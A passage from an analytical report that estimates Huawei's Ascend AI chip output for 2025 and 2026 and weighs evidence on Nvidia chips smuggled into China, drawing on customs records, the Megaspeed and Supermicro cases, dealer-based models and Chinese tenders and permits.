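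Patel and colleagues also disagreed about domestic capacity, so a difference in definitions would not settle the dispute. They expected SMIC alone to produce the equivalent of 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025, although Huawei would lack the memory to finish them all. Still, Kessler's number is not absurd on the narrow reading. At a die yield of 18% and a packaging yield of 80%, 200,000 910Cs would take about 3,000 wafers a month, or 7% of the advanced capacity SemiAnalysis estimated for SMIC at the end of 2025. SMIC could have given Huawei that little, since phone chips are smaller and waste fewer wafers.

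凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, reports that the market research firm IDC found Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2025. If Kessler's forecast covered total shipments, Huawei had already exceeded it by midyear. IDC's count cannot be used to test the forecast if Kessler meant only chips with Chinese dies, since all 300,000 could have contained TSMC dies.

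Estimates for 2024 differed similarly. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a report that Huawei made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year, less than half of SemiAnalysis's estimate for all Ascend chips.

### Forecasts for 2026

Mistaking dies for chips would more than double Huawei's reported production plan. Sources told Bloomberg in 2025 that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and as many as 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Gulf News adds a target of 100,000 units for a new chip with four dies. Each 910C has two dies, so the two targets add up to exactly 1.6 million dies, which means the plan was for about 700,000 chips.

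US officials concluded that Huawei would be able to produce "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. That is at least ten times the figure Kessler had given Congress for 2025. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a report that the estimate influenced the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The published accounts do not explain how the officials reached their estimate, but an analyst could reach such a number by counting SMIC's potential dies and ignoring memory, as in SemiAnalysis's hypothetical 5 million.

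Forecasts based on Chinese memory are far lower. The newsletter Substrate estimated that this memory could support about 590,000 910Cs. At eight stacks each, those chips would need 4.7 million stacks, more than twice as many as SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to produce.

Assumptions about timing can cause a gap of that size. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by 12 would assume that CXMT ran at the higher rate from January. Epoch AI treated 30,000 as the rate reached in December and allowed five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip. The two adjustments cut its estimate of how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM in 2026 to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been.

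Epoch AI nevertheless has a median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026, because it counts four supplies of memory:

| Chip | Memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably similar to the kind in phones | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old Samsung stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

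Half of these chips do not use HBM. Patel and colleagues considered slower memory in 2025 but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei instead designed the 950PR for reading prompts, where memory speed matters less. Any production estimate based on the scarcest input can fail in this way, because a company short of a part has a strong reason to design a chip that does not need it.

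Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker support than it looks, because half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans. Epoch AI estimated the other half by counting memory.

The comparison with Nvidia depends much less on the exact number of Huawei chips. Epoch AI converts Huawei's 1.5 million chips into 880,000 H100e and Nvidia's 5.9 million into 23 million H100e, so Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has on average about a seventh of the computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Huawei reaches only 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also estimated 4% for 2026, assuming Huawei makes 2 million chips, which it called very aggressive. Its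 aggressive case for 2025 was 800,000 chips, the same number Epoch AI now estimates for that year.

### Shipments in the first half of 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China between January and June 2026, according to IDC data reported by 凤凰网. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier. TechNode reports the market shares in *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The table shows how many accelerators Huawei would have to ship in the second half of the year to meet each forecast.

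| Forecast | Chips in 2026 | Needed from July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | Already exceeded |
| Substrate, Chinese memory only | 590,000 | 18,000 |
| Huawei's plan as reported in 2025 | about 700,000 | 128,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 928,000 |
| Council on Foreign Relations, aggressive case | 2 million | 1.43 million |
| US officials, reading "a few" as three | 3 million | 2.43 million |

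The evidence favors Epoch AI's estimate and the plan reported in the Wall Street Journal, though Huawei was behind the pace needed for either. If shipments continued at the first-half rate, they would total 1.14 million for the year. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship 62% more in the second half than in the first, which is possible because it did not plan to release the 950DT until the fourth quarter. A total of several million looks very unlikely.

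SemiAnalysis was wrong to predict a fall, at least in the number of chips. But its forecast assumed no smuggling, and its reasoning about HBM may still be right. If half of the accelerators shipped by June were 950PRs, as in Epoch AI's mix for the whole year, only about 286,000 contained HBM, and the old stock could have supplied most of those. SemiAnalysis's projection of 805,000 for 2025 has held up better. If shipments in the second half of 2025 were between those of the half-years before and after, the year's total was between about 600,000 and 870,000.

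Other signs suggest that supply is short. According to TrendForce, the price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by the time of a later Reuters report, and the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. TrendForce also reports that CXMT has begun making HBM3E, a more advanced generation of HBM, but only on a small scale. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand. These signs don't establish that memory is the cause, because prices would also rise if Chinese buyers who could no longer get Nvidia's chips turned to Huawei.

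Huawei's expected revenue provides a rougher check and suggests a lower number. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. At 7 yuan to the dollar, that equals sales of 1.4 million chips if all of them were 950PRs sold at the January price. Epoch AI's mix includes more expensive chips and would bring in about $18 billion, using its assumed price of $20,000 for the 950DT. Discounts for large customers could explain some of the gap, as could the chips that Huawei keeps for its own cloud, which earn no sales revenue. Huawei may also be making fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks.

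### Where companies publish their revenue

Epoch AI uses the same accounting for the four largest American chip designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and gets much narrower estimates. TSMC publishes its quarterly revenue from each process node. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers. Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price of $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers, then divides by TSMC's assumed 90% share of advanced capacity to get a world total of 445,000. Its price range of $17,000 to $22,000 would put TSMC's output between about 364,000 and 471,000. SemiAnalysis separately estimated 385,000.

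Epoch AI then approaches the same wafers from the buyers' side. It infers chip sales from the designers' revenue and reverses the formula for output:

wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Because TSMC finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold, Epoch AI assigns 77% of each quarter's wafers to the quarter before. It also adds chips that designers made but did not sell, which an estimate based on revenue would leave out. When the US government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same range, which is good evidence that Epoch AI's cost model is roughly right.

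Epoch AI's estimates also mostly agree with those of outside analysts. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia used 187,000 wafers of TSMC's advanced packaging in 2024, and JP Morgan estimated 192,000. For Google's chips in 2025, Epoch AI estimated 81,000 wafers and another research firm about 80,000, but JP Morgan estimated 96,000. JP Morgan counts these wafers under Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, so its figure may include chips for Broadcom's other customers.

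Nvidia's chip production is easier to estimate than Huawei's because Nvidia and its suppliers both publish figures for the same trade. If Epoch AI overestimated Nvidia's production badly enough, its estimate would require more wafers or memory than the suppliers sold. Huawei publishes no comparable account of its Ascend production, so analysts have to guess SMIC's yield and how many of SMIC's wafers go to Huawei. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed by a factor of four, while Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis differ by 4% to 13% on TSMC's quarterly output of 3-nanometer wafers that year. Estimates are also less certain for American companies that disclose less. Google's balance sheet leaves out its unfinished chips because its partners hold them, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's production in the first quarter of 2026 runs from 261,000 to 628,000 chips.

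Subtracting the estimated purchases of companies that publish data from world HBM sales can also reveal a buyer that publishes nothing. In the fourth quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not attribute $2.65 billion of the world's $7.5 billion in HBM sales to the four chip designers it tracks. This remainder fell to about $940 million in the next quarter, after the export controls took effect. At 16 gigabytes per stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the 7 million Samsung stacks in SemiAnalysis's estimate would account for $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion of the fourth-quarter remainder. Smaller chip designers and errors in the model also contribute to the remainder, and Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than any single quarter. The method will detect less of Huawei's memory as CXMT's production grows, because Epoch AI estimates world supply mainly from the accounts of SK Hynix and Micron.

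## Smuggled chips estimated from customs records and court cases

Counts of Huawei's production leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers obtain in breach of American export controls. Most of these chips are first sold lawfully and later diverted to buyers who are not allowed to have them. Their early paperwork is therefore ordinary, and analysts look for the point where the paperwork stops matching the hardware.

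### Customs records

When goods cross a border, the importer or exporter files a customs entry listing the product code, quantity, value, country of manufacture, the country the goods are coming from or going to, and the names of the sender and recipient. Governments publish monthly totals by product and country, without names. For some countries, data companies also sell the individual entries, which can identify a buyer and sometimes the exact chip model.

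AI servers are hard to identify in customs records because product codes describe the type of machine, not its speed. A server with eight of Nvidia's best chips usually falls under heading 8471, for data processing machines, along with laptops and ordinary office servers. Boards sold separately may fall under a heading for computer parts. Price helps to distinguish AI servers from other machines, although a smuggler can declare a false value as easily as a false product. Chinese dealers charged about $489,000 for a suitcase-sized rack of restricted chips in 2025, according to PC Gamer, while an ordinary server costs a small fraction of that.

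The destination on a customs entry is only the next declared stop. If one company imports a server into Malaysia and another sends it to Hong Kong three months later, nothing in the two entries shows that it is the same server unless both include its serial number.

Analysts can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. Suppose country A records $500 million of server exports to country B, but B records only $350 million of server imports from A. The missing $150 million of servers may have gone elsewhere, or they may have sat in a free-trade zone that B leaves out of its statistics, arrived the following year, or entered B under a different product code. Importing countries usually include freight in the value and exporting countries do not, so B's figure should be higher than A's, which makes the gap slightly more suspicious. An analyst would next check whether a third country,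 such as Hong Kong, recorded about $150 million of unexpected servers. The comparison misses smuggling if the smuggler makes the same false declaration at both ends, or if the servers arrive in B and later leave undeclared.

Records that name the chips are good evidence of individual shipments but give very low totals. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly, and says its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume. The Financial Times estimated that Chinese dealers sold $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in about three months of 2025, about 75 times the value of the shipments C4ADS found.

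### Singapore and the billing address

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but Nvidia said in its annual report that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. Customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing, so a company can pay for servers from an office there and have them delivered from Taiwan to Texas. Some observers assumed that the chips billed to Singapore had been shipped there. Because Singapore has nowhere near enough data centers to hold them, these observers concluded that many had gone on to China. Their assumption overestimated the flow of chips into Singapore at least ninefold.

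Some suspect servers did pass through Singapore. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain chips under US export controls, according to a transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. He could not say where they went next, because "we have no visibility beyond our borders," and had asked the United States and Malaysia for information. In July 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges of fraud and money laundering, and charges against four companies, three of them in the Aperia group. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the Aperia case involved about 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. If the allegations are true, this is a serious smuggling case, but the amount is only about 1% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore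 in that fiscal year.

### Megaspeed

Accountants and nuclear inspectors look for missing goods with a material balance, which compares recorded stock, arrivals and departures with what inspectors count. For a company that started with no chips, the calculation is:

unexplained chips = recorded arrivals − recorded departures − chips counted on site

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese gaming firm in 2023, is the largest case of this kind. It rents computing power to customers including the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and quickly became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. In late 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. The figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's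 sites. If none of the imported chips had left legally, about 50,000 of them, or 37%, were unexplained.

The gap has several possible innocent explanations. Some chips may have been in storage. US officials had already found some still in boxes at a Malaysian data center, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. A chip that moved from Indonesia to Malaysia could appear as an import in both countries. Some chips may also have arrived too late for Nvidia's count. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Malaysian records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes these chips and Nvidia finished counting before they arrived, they would account for about a third of the gap.

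The gap could also be too small, because the import figure is a minimum and an inspection only shows where chips are on that day. Epoch AI counts all 2,400 chips in one order as diverted, even though the order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation.

In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inspections had found everything in place. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips they held. Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this. Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's purchases through other hardware companies, which it had given to US officials, was 50,000 chips too low. This might explain how Nvidia could find everything in place while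 customs records showed a large gap, since inspectors working from an incomplete sales list would not look for the chips it omitted. The match between the two figures of 50,000 may also be a coincidence.

The November 2025 imports came five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed. The chips could have come through an intermediary. Trade records from ImportGenius show that most of Megaspeed's early purchases came from the American branch of a sanctioned Chinese company, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*.

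Official investigators have not said publicly that chips went from Megaspeed to China. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal one, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In February 2026 police in Singapore found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offense, although they issued a warning for giving inaccurate information. On November 23, 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. In the rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not say that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Singapore's prime minister said the next day that the country's investigation would continue,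 according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

The first hardware turned up four days after the blacklisting. Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of a GB300 rack in Chinese loan documents, which showed that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan. According to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026), they entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. The rack was in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation."

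On November 30 Gigabyte said it was checking whether the Nvidia server found in Shanghai was a rack it had shipped to a client in Malaysia in 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). TechSpot's headline, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), presents the match as confirmed. Nobody has published the client's name or the route to Shanghai.

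The rack is good evidence that restricted chips reached that site, and it makes diversion through Megaspeed more likely than the customs gap alone did. It does little to show how many chips were diverted, because a rack of this type holds 72 chips, about 0.14% of the 50,000. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. A published list of serial numbers and locations would settle much of the question if someone other than Megaspeed's lawyers could check it.

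### The Supermicro indictment

Customs records show that chips are missing from where they should be, and prosecutors can obtain messages and invoices that show where the chips went. These messages can also reveal intent, which customs data would rarely do so plainly. In one US case, court records contain screenshots of a chat in which a man drafted a pitch for moving Nvidia chips to China, and his business partner allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" (Fortune, 2026).

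In the largest case, prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent many of them to China. The indictment supports some of that amount better than the rest. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The other rows of the table assume the same mix of chips.

| What prosecutors allege | Value of servers | H100e |
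|---|---|---|
| The front company bought them | $2.5 billion | 141,000 |
| "Most" of them went to China | over $1.25 billion | over 70,000 |
| They went to China in April and May 2025 | $510 million | about 29,000 |

Only the last row gives a specific amount for servers that reached China. The claim about "most" of the servers rests partly on the front company's lack of space to store or use what it bought. All three rows are the prosecutors' account before a trial. The indictment does not give $2.5 billion as the value of deliveries to China, so an analyst who counts the full amount as smuggled compute goes beyond what prosecutors allege.

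Separate documents show that restricted Supermicro servers reached China. Invoices from the Chinese tax authority record that a company called Sharetronic sold about 300 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. All but 32 were Supermicro machines. These invoices are better evidence of possession than an accusation would be, because the sellers had no obvious reason to invent them. The invoices do not show how the servers entered the country or whether the indicted employees were involved.

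A guilty plea can help show how many of the chips smugglers sought were actually delivered. The Wire China reports that a ring prosecuted in Texas sought around 7,000 chips. One man pleaded guilty and two others pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates reached China, about a quarter of the number sought.

### Epoch AI's estimate from known cases

In April 2026, Epoch AI combined these cases to estimate the total compute smuggled into China through 2025. It made one estimate from chips that left lawful supply chains and another from dealers' sales inside China. Both exclude compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

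The first estimate starts from a database of allegations. It leaves out attempts that are known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | Indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Customs records and Nvidia's counts |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Three brokers | 9,200 | 9,200 | Press reports |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 | Charges in Singapore |
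| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Four smaller cases | about 2,100 | about 1,750 | Court cases and press reports |

Epoch AI puts the total at about 282,000 H100e, slightly more than the sum of these rounded figures. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of it. Most of the cases that reached court were much smaller. One of the four smallest involved 400 older A100 chips, or 126 H100e, and appears to be the Florida scheme that the US Department of Justice alleges ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

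Epoch AI then reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumes that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers and zero to 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips reached China. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median of 80% and a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Finally, it divides the result by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered.

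Midpoint values roughly show how the corrections work. Half of Megaspeed's missing chips come to about 55,000 H100e, $1.9 billion worth of Supermicro servers to about 106,000, and all the other cases to 30,000, for a total of 191,000. Taking 80% of that gives 153,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives about 612,000. Epoch AI's full Monte Carlo simulation has a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

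### The detection rate

The last division matters more than all the other corrections together. Take a round 150,000 H100s that investigators have confirmed:

total smuggled = confirmed chips ÷ detection rate

| Detection rate | Total smuggled | Never detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | 1,350,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 | 37,500 |

The same evidence supports totals that differ by a factor of eight, depending on whether publicly known cases account for 80% or 10% of all smuggling. If they account for only 10%, there could be several more schemes as large as Supermicro's.

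Epoch AI's main text gives an interval of 10% to 80% for this rate, with a median of 25%, but a note gives 10% to 60%, with a median of 24.5%. The difference affects only the low end of the estimate, which in the example would be 250,000 at 60% instead of 187,500 at 80%. It is unclear which interval Epoch AI used for the published result.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion, about 25%, and corporate fraud, about 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. One weakness of the tax comparison is that tax authorities can audit a random sample of returns to estimate how much evasion they normally miss, but no agency has published a random check of where exported AI chips ended up.

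A single detection rate may also be misleading because large schemes are probably easier to detect than small ones. Suppose 120,000 of the 150,000 confirmed chips came from large schemes, of which investigators find 80%, and 30,000 came from small ones, of which they find 10%. The total would be 150,000 + 300,000, or 450,000, a quarter less than with a uniform rate of 25%. Accounting for delays in making cases public would instead raise the estimate. The Commerce Department held up Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so other cases from 2025 may still be under investigation. A count made in early 2026 would have missed those even if investigators had detected every scheme.

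### The estimate from dealers

Epoch AI's second estimate avoids the detection rate by starting from the Chinese market, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. It follows a method that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist developed at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank:

smuggled chips per year = number of dealers × chips per dealer ÷ share of chips that go through dealers

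Epoch AI estimated the number of dealers from news reports. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. Its interval for a dealer's annual sales was 204 to 12,000 chips. For the months when the United States blocked sales of the H20, it allowed for sales at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year per dealer, because the Financial Times reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. It assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips go through dealers, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%.

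The geometric midpoints of the 2024 ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips per dealer, or 120,000 chips in total. The expected total is higher because a few huge dealers raise the average far above what a typical dealer sells. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how large analysts think the biggest dealers are, and reporters know least about those dealers. Dealers may also exaggerate their sales to attract customers, and any chips they sell to each other are counted twice.

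This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined this estimate with the one from known cases, giving more weight to the latter, and got 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined estimate deserves some caution. Its published median is above 615,000, the midpoint of the two methods' medians, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the lower median (530,000) than to the higher one (700,000). This happened because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two distributions, and their long upper tails raise the average. Averaging also narrowed the interval. The upper end is about nine times the lower end for the cases and ten times for the dealers, but only five and a half times in the combined estimate. That extra precision is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely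 independent. If the analysts had instead drawn each value from one model or the other, the interval would have stayed about as wide as before.

### CNAS, ChinaTalk and the question of independence

The two other main public estimates are lower. CNAS's estimate covers 2024, and ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure. The table gives the medians from Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in parentheses.

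| H100e smuggled | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The left column doesn't sum to the total because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate differently. CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024, and ChinaTalk counted each as one H100e. Epoch AI assumed about a third were the weaker A100, which reduces the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e. With that correction, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000 H100e.

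For 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is 54% higher than ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips (280,000 against 216,000) and assumes that more of them were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which makes the average chip 19% more powerful. The Financial Times reported that the Blackwell B200 was the most sought-after and widely available chip on the Chinese market, which supports that assumption.

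Each median lies well inside the other two intervals, but this is weak evidence that any of them is right, because the estimates share methods and sources. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI built its dealer estimate on the CNAS model and received feedback from analysts at both CNAS and ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also rely on the same Financial Times investigation and Supermicro indictment. If journalists in 2024 overcounted the dealers, all three estimates are too high.

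The news about Supermicro alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 chips. In the rough calculation from midpoints, removing Supermicro would lower Epoch AI's estimate from known cases from about 612,000 to 274,000, because adjusting for the detection rate multiplies the number of confirmed chips by four. Epoch AI's two methods also overlap, since the Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers in its account of Chinese dealers, and some of them may be the same machines that appear in the indictment.

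The two cases that dominate the database are unresolved, because Megaspeed's chips have not been fully inventoried and the Supermicro case has not reached a trial verdict. The total from the same rough calculation would fall to about 434,000 if an inventory found every Megaspeed chip in Malaysia or Indonesia, and rise to about 725,000 if prosecutors proved that all $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers reached China. Both totals are well inside Epoch AI's interval, so resolving both cases would still leave most of the uncertainty about undetected smuggling.

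## Tenders, permits and company filings

Customs records and court cases cover chips that somebody has already bought. A computing project also needs land, electricity, contractors and money, and documents about these can reveal the project earlier, often before the operator owns any chips. Many of these documents record only a plan or a request, so they are weaker evidence of hardware than they may seem.

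### What each document can prove

| Document | Who issues it | When | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, energy or investment approval | Local or national government | Before construction | Intention |
| Public tender | Government or state-owned buyer | Before purchase | Intention |
| Contract award notice | The same buyer | After bidding | Agreement to purchase |
| Company register entry | Government registry, often through a commercial database | When a firm forms or changes owners | Who controls a buyer or supplier |
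| Share prospectus or company accounts | The company | When it raises money or reports spending | Planned or past spending |
| Loan document | Borrower or lender | When the borrower pledges assets | Possession, if it identifies the hardware |
| Job advertisement | Employer | Shortly before or during operation | Intention, sometimes use |
| Research paper | The people who used the chips | After the work | Use |

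An approval usually commits the applicant to very little. American permits are often public too, and analysts have used satellite images to check the permits for a site of the AI developer xAI.

A tender describes what a buyer wants and invites offers, but it may attract no suitable ones. An award notice is stronger evidence because it names a supplier that has agreed to sell. Reuters counted only awarded tenders in an early study of restricted chips, and reported that Chinese law requires agencies that buy for the state to check that a supplier can deliver before they announce a winner. Even an award doesn't prove delivery, and it may not give the number of chips. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator, sought more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips in two rounds of bidding. Such servers usually hold four to eight chips, so *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, from ChinaTalk,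 can give only a range for the number of chips, from about 36,000 to 74,000.

Company accounts show how much money has already been spent but rarely what hardware it bought. The Chinese magazine Caijing, whose findings ChinaTalk summarizes, used the capital spending of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as a guide to their chip purchases. Their combined capital spending was 50.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Caijing had no comparable figures for Huawei and ByteDance, which also run major computing centers, because neither is publicly listed.

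Some filings specify the chips. In October 2025 a company in Hubei province filed a plan to install 128 H200 servers for the telecom operator China Unicom by March 2026, at a cost of 307 million yuan, according to Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*. That is about 2.4 million yuan, or $340,000, per server, close to the price of about $307,000 per server on Sharetronic's tax invoices. The realistic budget suggests that the plan was serious, but it doesn't show that the servers arrived.

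Loan documents are seldom as useful as the ones that led reporters to the Nvidia rack in Shanghai, which included the rack's serial number. Job advertisements can reveal hardware because employers name it to attract engineers, but they may exaggerate for the same reason. Reuters found a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University who advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s. Research papers are better evidence that chips are being used. In November 2025, researchers at the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities reported training a model on four H200s.

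### The data centers planned in Xinjiang and Qinghai

Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (July 2025) analyzed investment approvals, tenders and company filings, and found that Chinese firms planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024 alone, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

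The firms wanted H100s and H200s, which Nvidia could not then sell to China. They planned to put about 80,500 of them, or 70%, in one compound in Yiwu, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, those chips could complete a training run of about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

There was much less evidence of progress than of planning. By June 2025 at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won contracts for AI computing services. Bloomberg reported that construction was continuing in Yiwu, but found no evidence that China had or could get 115,000 of the chips. The documents did not include the source of the chips, and the companies declined to explain it. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled.

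People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg that they had not known about the construction. They believed some banned chips were in China, but knew of no smuggling network that could get more than 100,000 and send them to one place. Their doubts about the quantity look weaker since the Supermicro case became public, because it allegedly involved about 80,000 chips, most of them sent to China. But a large supply of smuggled chips would not mean that anyone had gathered them in one compound.

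The projects may also have lacked permission to use enough electricity. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in November 2024 that the national planning agency had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers. The agency might make exceptions for centers that used Huawei chips and were in one of eight designated regions, but neither Xinjiang nor Qinghai is among those regions. If TMTPost was right, a project with local approval could still have been waiting for a quota.

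Even a finished and busy data center would not confirm that its operator got the Nvidia chips it planned to use, because it could have installed Huawei's instead. Some projects in Xinjiang planned to use both. Reuters describes a June 2025 tender for a center in Urumqi with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 gaming cards and 4,500 servers containing Huawei's Ascend 910C. Another project, in the north of the region, was to have 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and 100 with H100s or H200s.

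### Chips requested by the military and universities

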